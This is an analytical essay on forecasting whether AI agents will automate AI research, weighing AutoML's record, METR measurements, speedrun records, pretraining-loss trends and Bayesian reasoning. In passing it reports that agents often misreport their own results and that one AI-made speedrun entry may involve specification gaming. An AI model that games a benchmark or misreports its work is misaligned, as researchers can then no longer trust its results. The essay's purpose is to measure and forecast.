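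The companies' internal surveys have similar problems. In Anthropic's poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced roughly four times as much with AI as they would without it. METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in a risk report, and concluded that it gave little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. The poll of 130 had a better sample, but respondents still had to imagine how they would have worked without AI.

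METR recommends asking managers, who may judge the value of someone's work more realistically than the person doing it. It also suggests testing the hypothetical question by taking AI away from some respondents for a month.

### What uptake can establish

Of the four kinds of payoff that people claim for AutoML, agents have most clearly done better on wide use by expert practitioners. Researchers mainly publish papers about architecture search and do their own work by other means, but they use agents in that work. The declining office hours and METR's trouble in finding participants are hard to explain if agents are useless.

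But coding agents are more widely used partly because they have more chances to be useful. A researcher tunes hyperparameters now and then but writes or reads code almost every day. Agents could therefore be no better at coding than TPE is at tuning and still be far more popular. Researchers also lose more by giving up an agent than by giving up an optimizer, since they have to take back hours of tedious work rather than accept a slightly worse score. They may value being spared that work even when the agent doesn't help them produce more research.

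Nearly everyone who trains neural networks relies on automatic differentiation, and it sped up the field, but it didn't lead to automated research because people still had to decide what to build. The current uptake of coding agents is equally compatible with agents becoming a tool of this kind and with agents becoming researchers. Uptake is therefore better evidence for forecasts that agents will take over much of the work of carrying out research than for forecasts that they will choose its direction.

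High usage could be a misleading sign of autonomy. People may run more agents at once because each needs less attention, or because many attempts fail. Better measures would be the share of agents' results that researchers build on without correcting them, and the time researchers spend checking those results.

Researchers could also compare the two records more fairly by asking the same kind of people the same questions. They could send the 2019 survey to NeurIPS 2026 authors, with added questions about who chose the settings, wrote the code and proposed the idea. If most authors still chose the ideas themselves but left the settings and code to agents, that would confirm that agents had succeeded where AutoML did not, though at work that still leaves the main decisions to people.

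## Whether automation shows up as faster progress

Researchers can adopt a tool widely without their field progressing any faster. The usual test is to plot a measure of progress over many years and check whether the trend steepens around the time the tool arrived.

### A change of slope

Many measures of technical progress follow a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale. If $y$ is the logarithm of the measure at time $t$, and the tool arrived at $t_0$, the test fits

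$$y=a+bt+c\,\max(0,\,t-t_0)$$

where $b$ is the old slope and $c$ is the change. With this test, nobody has to judge how important a particular discovery was or who deserves the credit. It also picks up work by people whom AI helped, as well as work by agents alone.

The test needs a lot of data. If results arrive at a steady rate, the uncertainty in a slope is inversely proportional to the length of the period raised to the power 1.5, so it is eight times larger after eight months than after 32. A bent line also fits any data at least as well as a straight one because it has more parameters, an objection a commenter raised to *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong post about an earlier bend.

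A real bend in a trend can have causes other than automation. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so growth in the total speeds up as Anthropic's share rises, even if neither company's growth does. Secrecy is a further problem, since companies rarely publish their best training methods.

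### More vulnerabilities, but no clear change in optimization

In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR applied the test to every public series they could find. They took January 2026 as the possible breakpoint and mostly judged the graphs by eye. Discovery of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply.

| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | In 2026 | Annual pace compared with 2025 | Marked as found with AI in 2026 |
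|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 by June 24 | 8.3 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by August 5 | 10.9 times | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by August 4 | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 | 2.5 times | 26 |

Microsoft's vulnerability count rose steeply, although only 1.3% of the entries mention AI. Either most finders don't say how they found a flaw, or something other than AI contributed to the rise. The counts also overstate how much the change matters in practice. In cURL, 12 of the 15 AI-marked flaws were low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. Across all software, recorded vulnerabilities rose 45% in the first half of 2026, while vulnerabilities known to have been exploited rose 10%.

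Cunningham and Rush judged that progress in mathematics had likely accelerated, but that the acceleration was hard to measure. By August, AI had helped solve three problems from five well-known lists, and it has solved other famous problems since. They saw no clear acceleration in seven optimization series.

| Series | What it measures | Recent record |
|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun | Time to train a small language model | Regular progress since September 2025; five records credited to AI |
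| CIFAR-10 speedrun | Time to train an image classifier | Newest acknowledged record set by AI |
| Hutter Prize | Compression of a fixed Wikipedia file | No change since October 2023 |
| Gurobi | Speed of a commercial optimization program | Gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% from 2022 to 2025 |
| MIPLIB | Best known solutions to a library of optimization problems | Largest waves in 2019 and 2020 |
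| Stockfish | Strength of a chess program on fixed hardware | About 50 Elo points a year; no gain credited to AI |
| Matrix multiplication | Best proved bound on the growth of the number of operations | From 2.3737 to 2.371339 since 2010 |

Only four of the seven series are useful for detecting a bend in 2026, and they have about seven months of data after the breakpoint. Gurobi's latest release dates from 2025, so its series can't show one. The Hutter Prize and matrix multiplication series change so rarely that a few months without a change mean little.

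METR offers four possible explanations for the contrast. People may have spent far more on finding vulnerabilities. In April, for example, Anthropic promised up to $100 million of model credits for finding and fixing them. Language models may also be better at some kinds of discovery than others, companies may keep some discoveries secret, and some of the data may be poor.

Secrecy is a plausible explanation for training methods. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had sped up one operation in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut training time by 1%, and gains like this don't enter a public data series. Secrecy is a poor explanation for Stockfish, because the program is open source and an outside party tests every version over 20,000 games. Low spending or real difficulty is a better explanation for Stockfish.

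The series also differ in what they count. Ten times as many agents may find nearly ten times as many bugs, until the easy ones run out. A speed record has to beat every earlier one, so ten times as many attempts usually bring much less than ten times the improvement. AI research includes both kinds of work, since fixing faults in training code is like searching for bugs and improving a well-tuned recipe is like trying to beat a speed record.

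### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is the closest of the seven series to frontier AI research. Contestants train a language model with 124 million weights to a fixed loss on web text, as fast as they can on eight H100 GPUs. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. In *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*, Manish Shetty of METR (2026) used Claude Code to help classify every record.

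Most of the speedup came from fairly simple changes. Shallow changes, such as adopting a new software library, and moderate ones, such as a better batch-size schedule, together gave about a 21-fold speedup, while deeper ideas gave only about 1.5-fold. By origin, ideas taken directly from papers or software gave 6.7-fold, adapted ideas 3.0-fold, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6-fold. The contest's most important invention, the Muon optimizer, did, however, also prove useful in large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

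This history makes a change in the rate of progress hard to interpret. Most of the first 20 records brought the contest up to date with published research, so early progress was unusually fast, and an AI-driven acceleration would have to stand out against that pace. Progress then nearly stopped from January to August 2025 and resumed in September. Cunningham and Rush think it conceivable that contestants' unreported use of AI caused some of the later speedup.

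By April 2026 the official history credited four records to an AI agent together with a human:

- Hiverge improved distributed training and the gating of skip connections.
- Locus merged several steps of the loss calculation into one GPU program.
- Aster improved how GPU programs read memory.
- Station raised the lowest learning rate and started training on shorter sequences.

Station also found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. By August, agents had set five records. Shetty rated the first four as shallow to moderate, but a random sample of recent human records would look similar. The teams didn't disclose how much compute the agents used, how many attempts failed or how closely people directed them.

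In July METR reported on its own agents, which it had started from the March record of 85.56 seconds to find their "expenditure horizon". This is the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement; with less money, the agent achieves more. Interviews with two prolific contestants suggested that a 1% speedup takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500.

METR spent more than $10,000 and estimated horizons between zero and $3,000. At the rate humans achieve, $3,000 buys a speedup of about 1.2%, or one second. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared on retesting, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements. METR calls its setup inefficient because experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, but it doubts that a cheaper setup would have raised the maximum speedup much. The best current models are considerably stronger than these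 four.

In 2026, Prime Intellect's agents beat their human baseline in a version of the contest that counts training steps rather than time, so a series of training times doesn't include the result. The agents did this without a fundamentally new method.

The CIFAR-10 speedrun shows a similar pattern. Contestants race to train a classifier to 94% accuracy on a single A100 GPU. Hiverge's system cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%. A later entry made with Claude Fable has a claimed time of 1.828 seconds, but the contest has not acknowledged it, and it may involve specification gaming. Cunningham and Rush note that neither improvement is exceptionally large by the contest's past standards.

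### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Frontier models gave a very different signal in November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. The measure is log-perplexity on a fixed set of text from OpenAI's own code:

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% to 47%.

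Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to METR's plot of the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. The usual scaling law would predict the opposite. If compute grows at a steady rate $g$, so that $C$ is proportional to $e^{gt}$, the law $L=L_\infty+aC^{-\alpha}$ gives a yearly fall of

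$$\alpha g\,(L-L_\infty)$$

which shrinks as the loss approaches its floor. A sevenfold acceleration therefore requires much faster growth in compute, better methods or both.

The factor of seven is rough. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. The old slope was also close to zero. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He also passes on concerns that OpenAI changed its tokenizer along the way, which may affect the comparison, and that the test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artifact, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

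Anthropic published its own curve on December 4. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was flat. The companies used different test data, so the curves aren't directly comparable. Anthropic's curve bends less, which suggests that much of the bend in OpenAI's curve comes from OpenAI's slow years before 2026.

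### Agents, a backlog or reinforcement learning

The fall sped up in February, but AI agents are unlikely to have caused the start of that change. In March, OpenAI's agents were completing only 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, and the research behind a model is done months before its release. Codex's help with GPT-6.2 Astra may have contributed to the later part of the faster fall.

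In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) proposes an explanation that doesn't require agents. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then apply human ideas that had been delayed, use computing power it had been unable to use before, and follow with several larger runs in quick succession. gw calls this the "null hypothesis to beat" and argues that METR was wrong to leave it out of its report.

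Mowshowitz's reading of the graph supports part of this. GPT-5.5, the model that Spud became, has about the same loss as GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. So the first part of the fall brought the company back to a level it had already reached. If a backlog caused the bend, the fair comparison is with the average over the whole period since late 2022, which is a little under 0.05 a year on METR's fitted lines. The pace in 2026 is then still about three times the average, instead of seven, and a backlog can't sustain that for long.

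A third explanation concerns capability indexes, which combine many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time that reasoning models and large-scale reinforcement learning arrived. According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, only OpenAI's scores accelerated then. Anthropic's growth sped up only in late 2025, also by a factor of about two. If each company sped up once, Anthropic's acceleration may have come from the same reinforcement learning arriving later, which would explain it without coding agents.

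METR assessed Anthropic's acceleration in a report of November 5. According to Davidson's summary (2026, *Updates from METR report*), progress roughly doubled in speed without faster growth in training compute, and METR guesses that AI was the main cause. METR also thinks that other factors probably contributed in late 2025, but the published version redacts the details. dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) redrew METR's graph several ways and found that a one-time jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits well. Two of the 11 researchers quoted in the report mentioned hiring, which is another possible cause.

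Reinforcement learning is a reasonable explanation for Anthropic's index scores, though people suspected that Anthropic was already using the technique for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. It does not directly explain OpenAI's loss curve because, as Kaplan points out, pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

### Why the indexes did not bend with the loss

If OpenAI's loss reflects capability, the indexes should have bent in early 2026 too. According to Techkoll, neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's did. In a December 5 note, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggest a reason. Models differ in how well they predict text and how well they use a long output, such as many steps of written reasoning, and the balance between the two has varied over time in OpenAI's models. The indexes let models write at length, so better use of that output can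 raise scores even when loss does not change. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and the note received less review than METR's reports.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers some evidence that a good deal of progress doesn't appear in the loss. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, capability scores still rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

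But this explains a straight index in 2026 only if gains from longer outputs slowed just as gains from pretraining sped up. That could happen if OpenAI moved effort from longer outputs to pretraining. Researchers could check this by testing all 13 models with a small, fixed limit on output. If the hypothesis is right, scores under that limit should bend in early 2026 along with the loss.

### What would separate the explanations

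The most useful missing figure is the training compute of each model on the curve. With it, outsiders could see how much of the fall came from larger training runs. OpenAI could also train small models of several sizes with its 2024 and 2026 recipes, much as Patel and Han did with public recipes and data. If the 2024 recipe did nearly as well as the 2026 recipe when both used 2026 compute, larger runs would be the main cause of the fall.

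Compute and ideas may not be entirely separable. Patel and Han argue that much model research was valuable mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable, for instance by keeping big runs stable. If OpenAI's repair of pretraining was research of this kind, a better idea made a larger run possible.

To separate human ideas from agents' ideas, a company would need to record who or what first proposed each change in a recipe, the date of the proposal, and how much the loss rises without the change. If most of the gain came from changes that people proposed in 2024 and 2025, gw would be right. Agents could still have sped up the testing, so the company should also compare how long similar ideas took to reach a finished model before and after it adopted agents.

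Results from 2027 will also help. If gw's explanation is right, the fall in loss should slow that year as the backlog runs out, unless something else takes over. Pachocki expects the reverse, and writes that an avalanche of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. Neither outcome would be decisive, because a large increase in compute could also keep the loss falling.

### AutoML's mark on comparable series

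AutoML did contribute to such series. The early NanoGPT records used squared ReLU, an activation function that So and colleagues' search found in 2021. It was one of many imported changes, and people chose it from the literature.

Image recognition, where architecture search was most active, provides the best case that automation sped up progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* cites a finding by Hernandez and Brown that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, had fallen 44-fold. The most efficient network in that comparison, EfficientNet, came from an architecture search at Google. But one good result at the end of the series doesn't establish that efficiency began to improve faster.

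Researchers could run the same test on language models with a breakpoint in 2016 or 2017. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* plots the log-perplexity of 231 models against their date and training compute. But even a clear bend in the trend would be hard to attribute to AutoML, because the Transformer also appeared in 2017.

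## Choosing a reference class and weighing the record

Nobody has worked out exactly how much AutoML sped up the field, but forecasters still need a starting probability. The common shortcut is to take the frequency of an outcome among similar past cases, which are called a reference class. The reference class for automated AI research could include AutoML, compilers or chess programs, and these would give very different starting probabilities.

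Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Any event belongs to many classes, and its probability depends on which one we use. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects every account of probability that is informative enough to guide action, including those that don't define probability as a frequency. His partial solution is to treat all probabilities as conditional. The chance that agents will automate research given that they resemble AutoML then differs from the chance given that they resemble chess programs. Both can be correct, but the forecaster still has to decide which to act on.

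### The outside view and its misuse

*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) gives the best-known argument for using reference classes. It calls this approach the outside view and contrasts it with the inside view, which starts from plans and scenarios for the project at hand. People tend to think of their own problem as unique and neglect the statistics of similar ones, so inside-view forecasts are too optimistic.

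Their example is a project that Kahneman joined in 1976 to write a high school curriculum on judgment and decision making. After about a year, the team members estimated that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked an expert on the team how long similar teams had taken from that stage. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team ignored this and finished about eight years later.

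An AI company's plan for an automated researcher is an inside view too, so it is reasonable to check it against history. But the curriculum expert had several advantages that someone citing AutoML lacks. He knew of many teams that had all done nearly the same job, and he could say what share had failed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thinks people often claim the authority of the outside view without anything like this. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), he lists other things people do under that name, such as extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, or rejecting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. His impression is that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class. He likes reference classes, and objects only to people using their good reputation to justify weaker methods. He suggests that people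 drop the term and name the method they are using.

By Kokotajlo's standard, the four-premise argument from AutoML is an analogy, which needs less similarity than a reference class and can rest on a small sample. The argument still has some value, but it can't supply a frequency. Discounting a forecast because "AI always takes longer than people say" is a bias correction. He points out that people usually choose the size of such a correction by intuition and don't consider biases in the other direction.

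### Three candidate classes

Earlier automation of AI design, which contains architecture search, hyperparameter optimization and AutoML-Zero, is the reference class closest in subject. None of these took over AI research, but they were closely related projects, partly by the same people, so they are hardly independent cases.

Programming tools are another candidate. Toner and colleagues report that some observers see AI in research as an ordinary extension of existing software, comparable to programming languages replacing machine code or spreadsheets replacing paper. Chan, Padarath and colleagues use a similar analogy to suggest that AI might help people oversee more complex research, as higher-level languages let people write more complex software that still behaves roughly as intended. The analogy is weakest on reliability, since compiler bugs are rare while agents often misreport their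 own results. Research agents also already try, if badly, to decide what research to do, whereas compilers play no part in deciding what program to write.

The third class contains fields where early automation was weak and a later method was strong, as in chess, Go and, most recently, mathematics.

A standard formula, Laplace's rule of succession, shows how much the choice matters. If something happened in $k$ of $n$ past cases, the rule puts the probability that it will happen in the next one at

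$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

The cases below are only illustrative. "Took over" means that a program became as good as the best people at the field's central task.

| Class | Cases counted | Took over | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier automation of AI design | Architecture search, hyperparameter optimization, AutoML-Zero | 0 of 3 | 20% |
| Programming tools | Compilers, spreadsheets, automatic differentiation, code completion | 0 of 4 | 17% |
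| Weak automation, then strong | Chess, Go, mathematics | 3 of 3 | 80% |

Even within a class, the number depends on how we count. If all of AutoML is one case, the 20% becomes 33%.

The 80% figure is the least trustworthy because its class is defined by the outcome and includes only fields where strong automation followed weak automation. A fair version would include every field where early automation did little and a more general method then arrived, whether or not the new method succeeded. Failures are harder to remember, so the true frequency is probably well below what the famous cases suggest. None of the three classes provides the information about timing that a forecast for 2028 needs.

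### What the old record in mathematics failed to predict

The change in mathematics is recent and well documented. Automated theorem proving is much older than AutoML. The program Logic Theorist proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica* in 1956, and in 1996 another program settled the Robbins problem, a question in algebra from the 1930s. But successes on well-known open problems remained rare for decades.

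Language models didn't look promising at mathematics at first. High school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, yet by the end of 2025 AI systems were solving extremely hard problems written for top human experts. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that few mathematicians expected models to do so well so soon at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. Even then, doubt was reasonable because Olympiad problems, unlike research problems, are puzzles with known answers.

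The doubt didn't last long. In July 2026 an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939. On October 6 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, including a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a large part of the region where they might have been. *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) quotes the mathematician Tim Santens, who had thought of that result as "complete science fiction". On November 20 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, settled the Riemann hypothesis. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) says that by early December, AI systems or people relying heavily on them had solved dozens of open problems in a few months.

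A forecaster who had used the history of theorem proving as a reference class in 2024 would have put the chance of this close to zero. The old provers were a poor guide because they mostly searched for chains of formal steps without drawing on the mathematical literature, much as AutoML-Zero searched for programs without any prior knowledge of machine learning. Language models start from what mathematicians have published. Roman Sauer, another mathematician quoted in *Proofs and Prompts*, found a trick from his own papers in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that the paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

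In mathematics, recombining known ideas went much further than experts expected, and the same could be true of machine learning. This weakens the objection that agents can't fulfill the most ambitious forecasts because models trained on published work tend to propose variations on it.

Difficulty aside, the comparison is limited because OpenAI's model worked on about 4,000 open problems that people had already stated. Its success is strong evidence that AI can solve such problems, but weak evidence that it can come up with good ones itself.

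### Whether cheap verification explains the difference

The usual reason for setting mathematics aside is that its results take little effort to check. Fortune (2026) reports that others had verified the Jacobian result by the next morning. Of OpenAI's 372 results, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, but this can take little work. The formal statement of the zeta function result is nine lines long and uses a standard definition.

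A low success rate matters much less with a good checker. OpenAI's model produced results on a little over 9% of the problems it tried, and Leech and colleagues put the average computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. Suppose an agent makes 100 claims and ten are true. A perfect checker accepts only those ten. If the checker accepts every true claim but also 5% of the false ones, it lets through 4.5 false claims on average, and about 69% of the accepted claims are true. If it accepts 20% of the false ones, only about 36% are true.

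Checks in AI research are often unreliable. A lucky random seed or a poorly tuned baseline can make a useless method look good, and results from a small experiment may not hold for a large model. A reliable proof checker also helps during training, because a developer can reward a model for every proof that passes, but rewarding a model for convincing AI papers would mostly teach it to write convincingly.

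Mathematics is a poor guide to research whose results can't be checked quickly. But parts of AI research are also easy to check, such as making a GPU program faster or lowering the loss of a small model. If quick checking were enough, agents should already have transformed those parts. As of August 2026, however, METR had seen no clear acceleration in the NanoGPT speedrun, where a test run takes less than two minutes.

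Two things could explain this. First, the agents in the speedrun were mostly weaker than the models that produced the results in mathematics that autumn. Second, each speedrun record makes the next one harder, while solving one open problem usually leaves the others no harder. If the newest models still make little difference to the speedruns in 2027, the second explanation will look more likely, and mathematics will be a worse guide even to verifiable AI research.

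### Putting the record into Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine a starting probability with evidence. Let $H$ be a definite forecast, for example that by March 2028 an AI system will be able to carry out research projects from choosing the question to writing the paper. Let $E$ be the evidence that AutoML paid off modestly. In its odds form, the rule is

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \neg H)}$$

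The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable AutoML's modest record is if the forecast is true with how probable it is if the forecast is false. A ratio of 1 means the record is no evidence either way.

From even odds, a ratio of 0.8 gives odds of 0.8 to 1, which is a probability of $0.8/1.8$, or 44%. A ratio of 0.3 gives $0.3/1.3$, or 23%.

| Starting probability | With a likelihood ratio of 0.8 | With a likelihood ratio of 0.3 |
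|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 7% |
| 50% | 44% | 23% |
| 80% | 76% | 55% |

With a likelihood ratio of 0.8, the forecast depends far more on the starting probability than on the AutoML record. The starting probability must also come from other evidence, because a forecaster who starts at 20% based on AutoML and then multiplies the odds by 0.8 for AutoML has counted the same evidence twice.

### Shared causes

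The ratio depends on why AutoML's gains were modest. It is nearer to 0.8 if the reasons were peculiar to AutoML, because the record would then have looked much the same whatever agents later did. If the reasons apply to any attempt to automate AI research, the record is real evidence against the forecasts, and the ratio is nearer to 0.3.

A small model makes this precise. Suppose there may be a general obstacle to automating AI research, for instance that nobody can judge an important new idea without a very large experiment. Let $a$ be the probability of a modest payoff from AutoML if the obstacle exists, and $b$ the probability if it doesn't. Let $g_1$ be the probability that the obstacle exists if the forecast is true, and $g_0$ the probability if the forecast is false. If the forecast affects AutoML's record only through the obstacle, the likelihood ratio is

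$$\frac{g_1a+(1-g_1)b}{g_0a+(1-g_0)b}$$

The table uses invented values of $a=0.9$, $g_1=0.1$ and $g_0=0.7$.

| Chance of a modest payoff without the obstacle ($b$) | Likelihood ratio | Probability, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.78 | 44% |
| 0.2 | 0.39 | 28% |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 21% |

So a skeptic who wants a ratio near 0.3 has to argue that AutoML would very probably have done well without a general obstacle. That is hard to believe for most forecasts about agents. Zoph and Le's controller could not have proposed a Transformer even if judging one had been easy, and choosing settings is a small part of a researcher's work. These limits alone would probably have kept AutoML's benefits modest, which makes $b$ high and the ratio close to 1.

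A lower ratio is reasonable for a forecast in which agents speed up AI by testing thousands of small models against a fixed score. AutoML tried almost exactly that, so the agents are more likely to share its limits. The ratio depends on what the forecaster expects agents to do, so no single discount is correct for all "automated AI research".

### How direct tests displace the old record

AutoML's record is relevant only because it might reveal an obstacle that also affects agents. Researchers can look for that obstacle directly by testing agents, and the more they learn from these tests, the less the record adds. If they knew for certain whether the obstacle exists, the record would add nothing, because $E$ would then be equally probable whether the forecast was true or false.

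If $b=0.2$, AutoML has a likelihood ratio of 0.39. If agents then do well in a test, with a result 20 times as likely if there is no obstacle, updating $g_1$ and $g_0$ moves AutoML's ratio to 0.75. If they do badly, with a result 20 times as likely if the obstacle exists, the ratio moves to 0.77. The forecast rises in the first case and falls in the second, but AutoML loses most of its influence in both.

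The direct tests so far are not very decisive. The shadow evaluations covered two papers, and InnovationEval used one published method as its target. OpenAI's success rates cover many more tasks, but only ones its researchers chose to delegate. AutoML's record therefore still deserves some weight, although a few more good experiments could remove most of it.

Direct tests also go out of date quickly. A forecaster in mid-2024 who ignored the old theorem provers and tested language models on mathematics would have seen them struggle with high school problems, and probably still have failed to predict how well they would do in 2026. The rate of improvement over the following year was a better guide than the level of performance at that moment. For agents, testing successive models on the same open-ended tasks would therefore be more useful than another single test, however careful.

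### Current forecasts and what they define

Forecasts with similar dates can describe very different events. In October 2025, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI's goal was a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. According to press accounts, such a system could set its own research questions. The date is a target, so it doesn't show how likely OpenAI thinks success is. The company could reasonably aim for 2028 while thinking it will probably be late. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, predicted in 2025 that an automated researcher was "a few years away". That prediction is too vague to score.

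Surveys give probabilities, but their questions are often much stricter. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) cites a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers gave at least a 50% chance that machines would be able to do all of an AI researcher's tasks by 2044. Individual answers ranged from years to centuries. The question was about machines that could do every kind of work, including AI research, and other wordings produced different dates. The 2044 figure therefore isn't very robust.

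For the same report, Owen interviewed eight AI researchers about the next five years.

| Researchers | Prediction in 2024 for the following five years |
|---|---|
| Two | Agents would write code and run experiments on their own from a description in ordinary language |
| Four | Assistants would improve and be helpful, but had little potential to automate tasks fully |
| Two | Coding tools would keep improving, with a modest effect on AI research |

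One of the least optimistic researchers called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. Two years later, the two optimists look closest to the truth. Agents already write research code and run hundreds of experiments from written instructions, although they often fail. All eight researchers expected automation to concentrate on implementation, rather than on forming hypotheses or analyzing results, and that has held up well so far. Eight people are too few to show that researchers in general underestimate progress, but these eight mostly did, whereas the AutoML analogy is a reason to worry about overestimating it.

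Owen's report discusses AutoML only as background and doesn't draw a base rate from it. Toner and colleagues don't mention AutoML in their report, even though their workshop was about automating AI research. They may have overlooked it, or they may think language models are too different from AutoML for the comparison to help.

### The disagreement at the CSET workshop

The workshop took place in July 2025, and Toner and colleagues published their report in January 2026. They found that participants often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation would proceed. The report sets out four:

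- Explosion: AI does a growing share of the research, each improvement speeds up the next, and remaining bottlenecks soon give way.
- Fizzle: AI also does a growing share, but each round of improvement requires more than the last one yields, so capabilities level off fairly early.
- Amdahl's law: some activities resist automation, and they limit the speed of the whole.
- Expanding pie: progress may be very fast, but it keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do.

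AutoML's modest record is somewhat less likely in a world heading for an explosion, but it fits the other three scenarios about equally well, so it can't help a forecaster choose among them. Those scenarios have quite different consequences, since people stay central to research in an expanding pie but might do very little of it in a fizzle.

Participants also interpreted the same facts differently. At the time, models were bad at operating a mouse and keyboard. Those who expected slow progress took this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress blamed the software around the models and thought better tools would fix the problem.

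Toner and colleagues propose several measurements that would help distinguish the four pictures. If people's remaining work kept changing as agents took over old tasks, that would favor the expanding pie over Amdahl's law. The share of computing power a company gives to AI-designed experiments would indicate how far its leaders trust agents' judgment. A company that dismissed junior research engineers while hiring research scientists would probably expect agents to take over the engineering soon, but not the science.

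They also arrange research tasks on a ladder with four rungs: software engineering, conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership. When they wrote, they knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs. InnovationEval and the shadow evaluations now test parts of the third. How fast agents climb from one rung to the next may give some warning of full automation, but the report cautions that there may be little data about the highest rung until shortly before it happens.

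Even with such evidence, each side could explain away an unwelcome result. Both sides could make that harder by stating in advance how probable they think a result is. Suppose the question is whether agents will have proposed most of the changes in some company's main training recipe by the end of 2027. If people who expect fast automation give this a 60% chance and skeptics give it 10%, a yes would multiply the odds in favor of fast automation by six, and a no would multiply them by $0.4/0.9$, or about 0.44. Someone who started at 50% would move to 86% after a yes or 31% after a no. Either result would move that person further than AutoML's record does at a likelihood ratio of 0.8.
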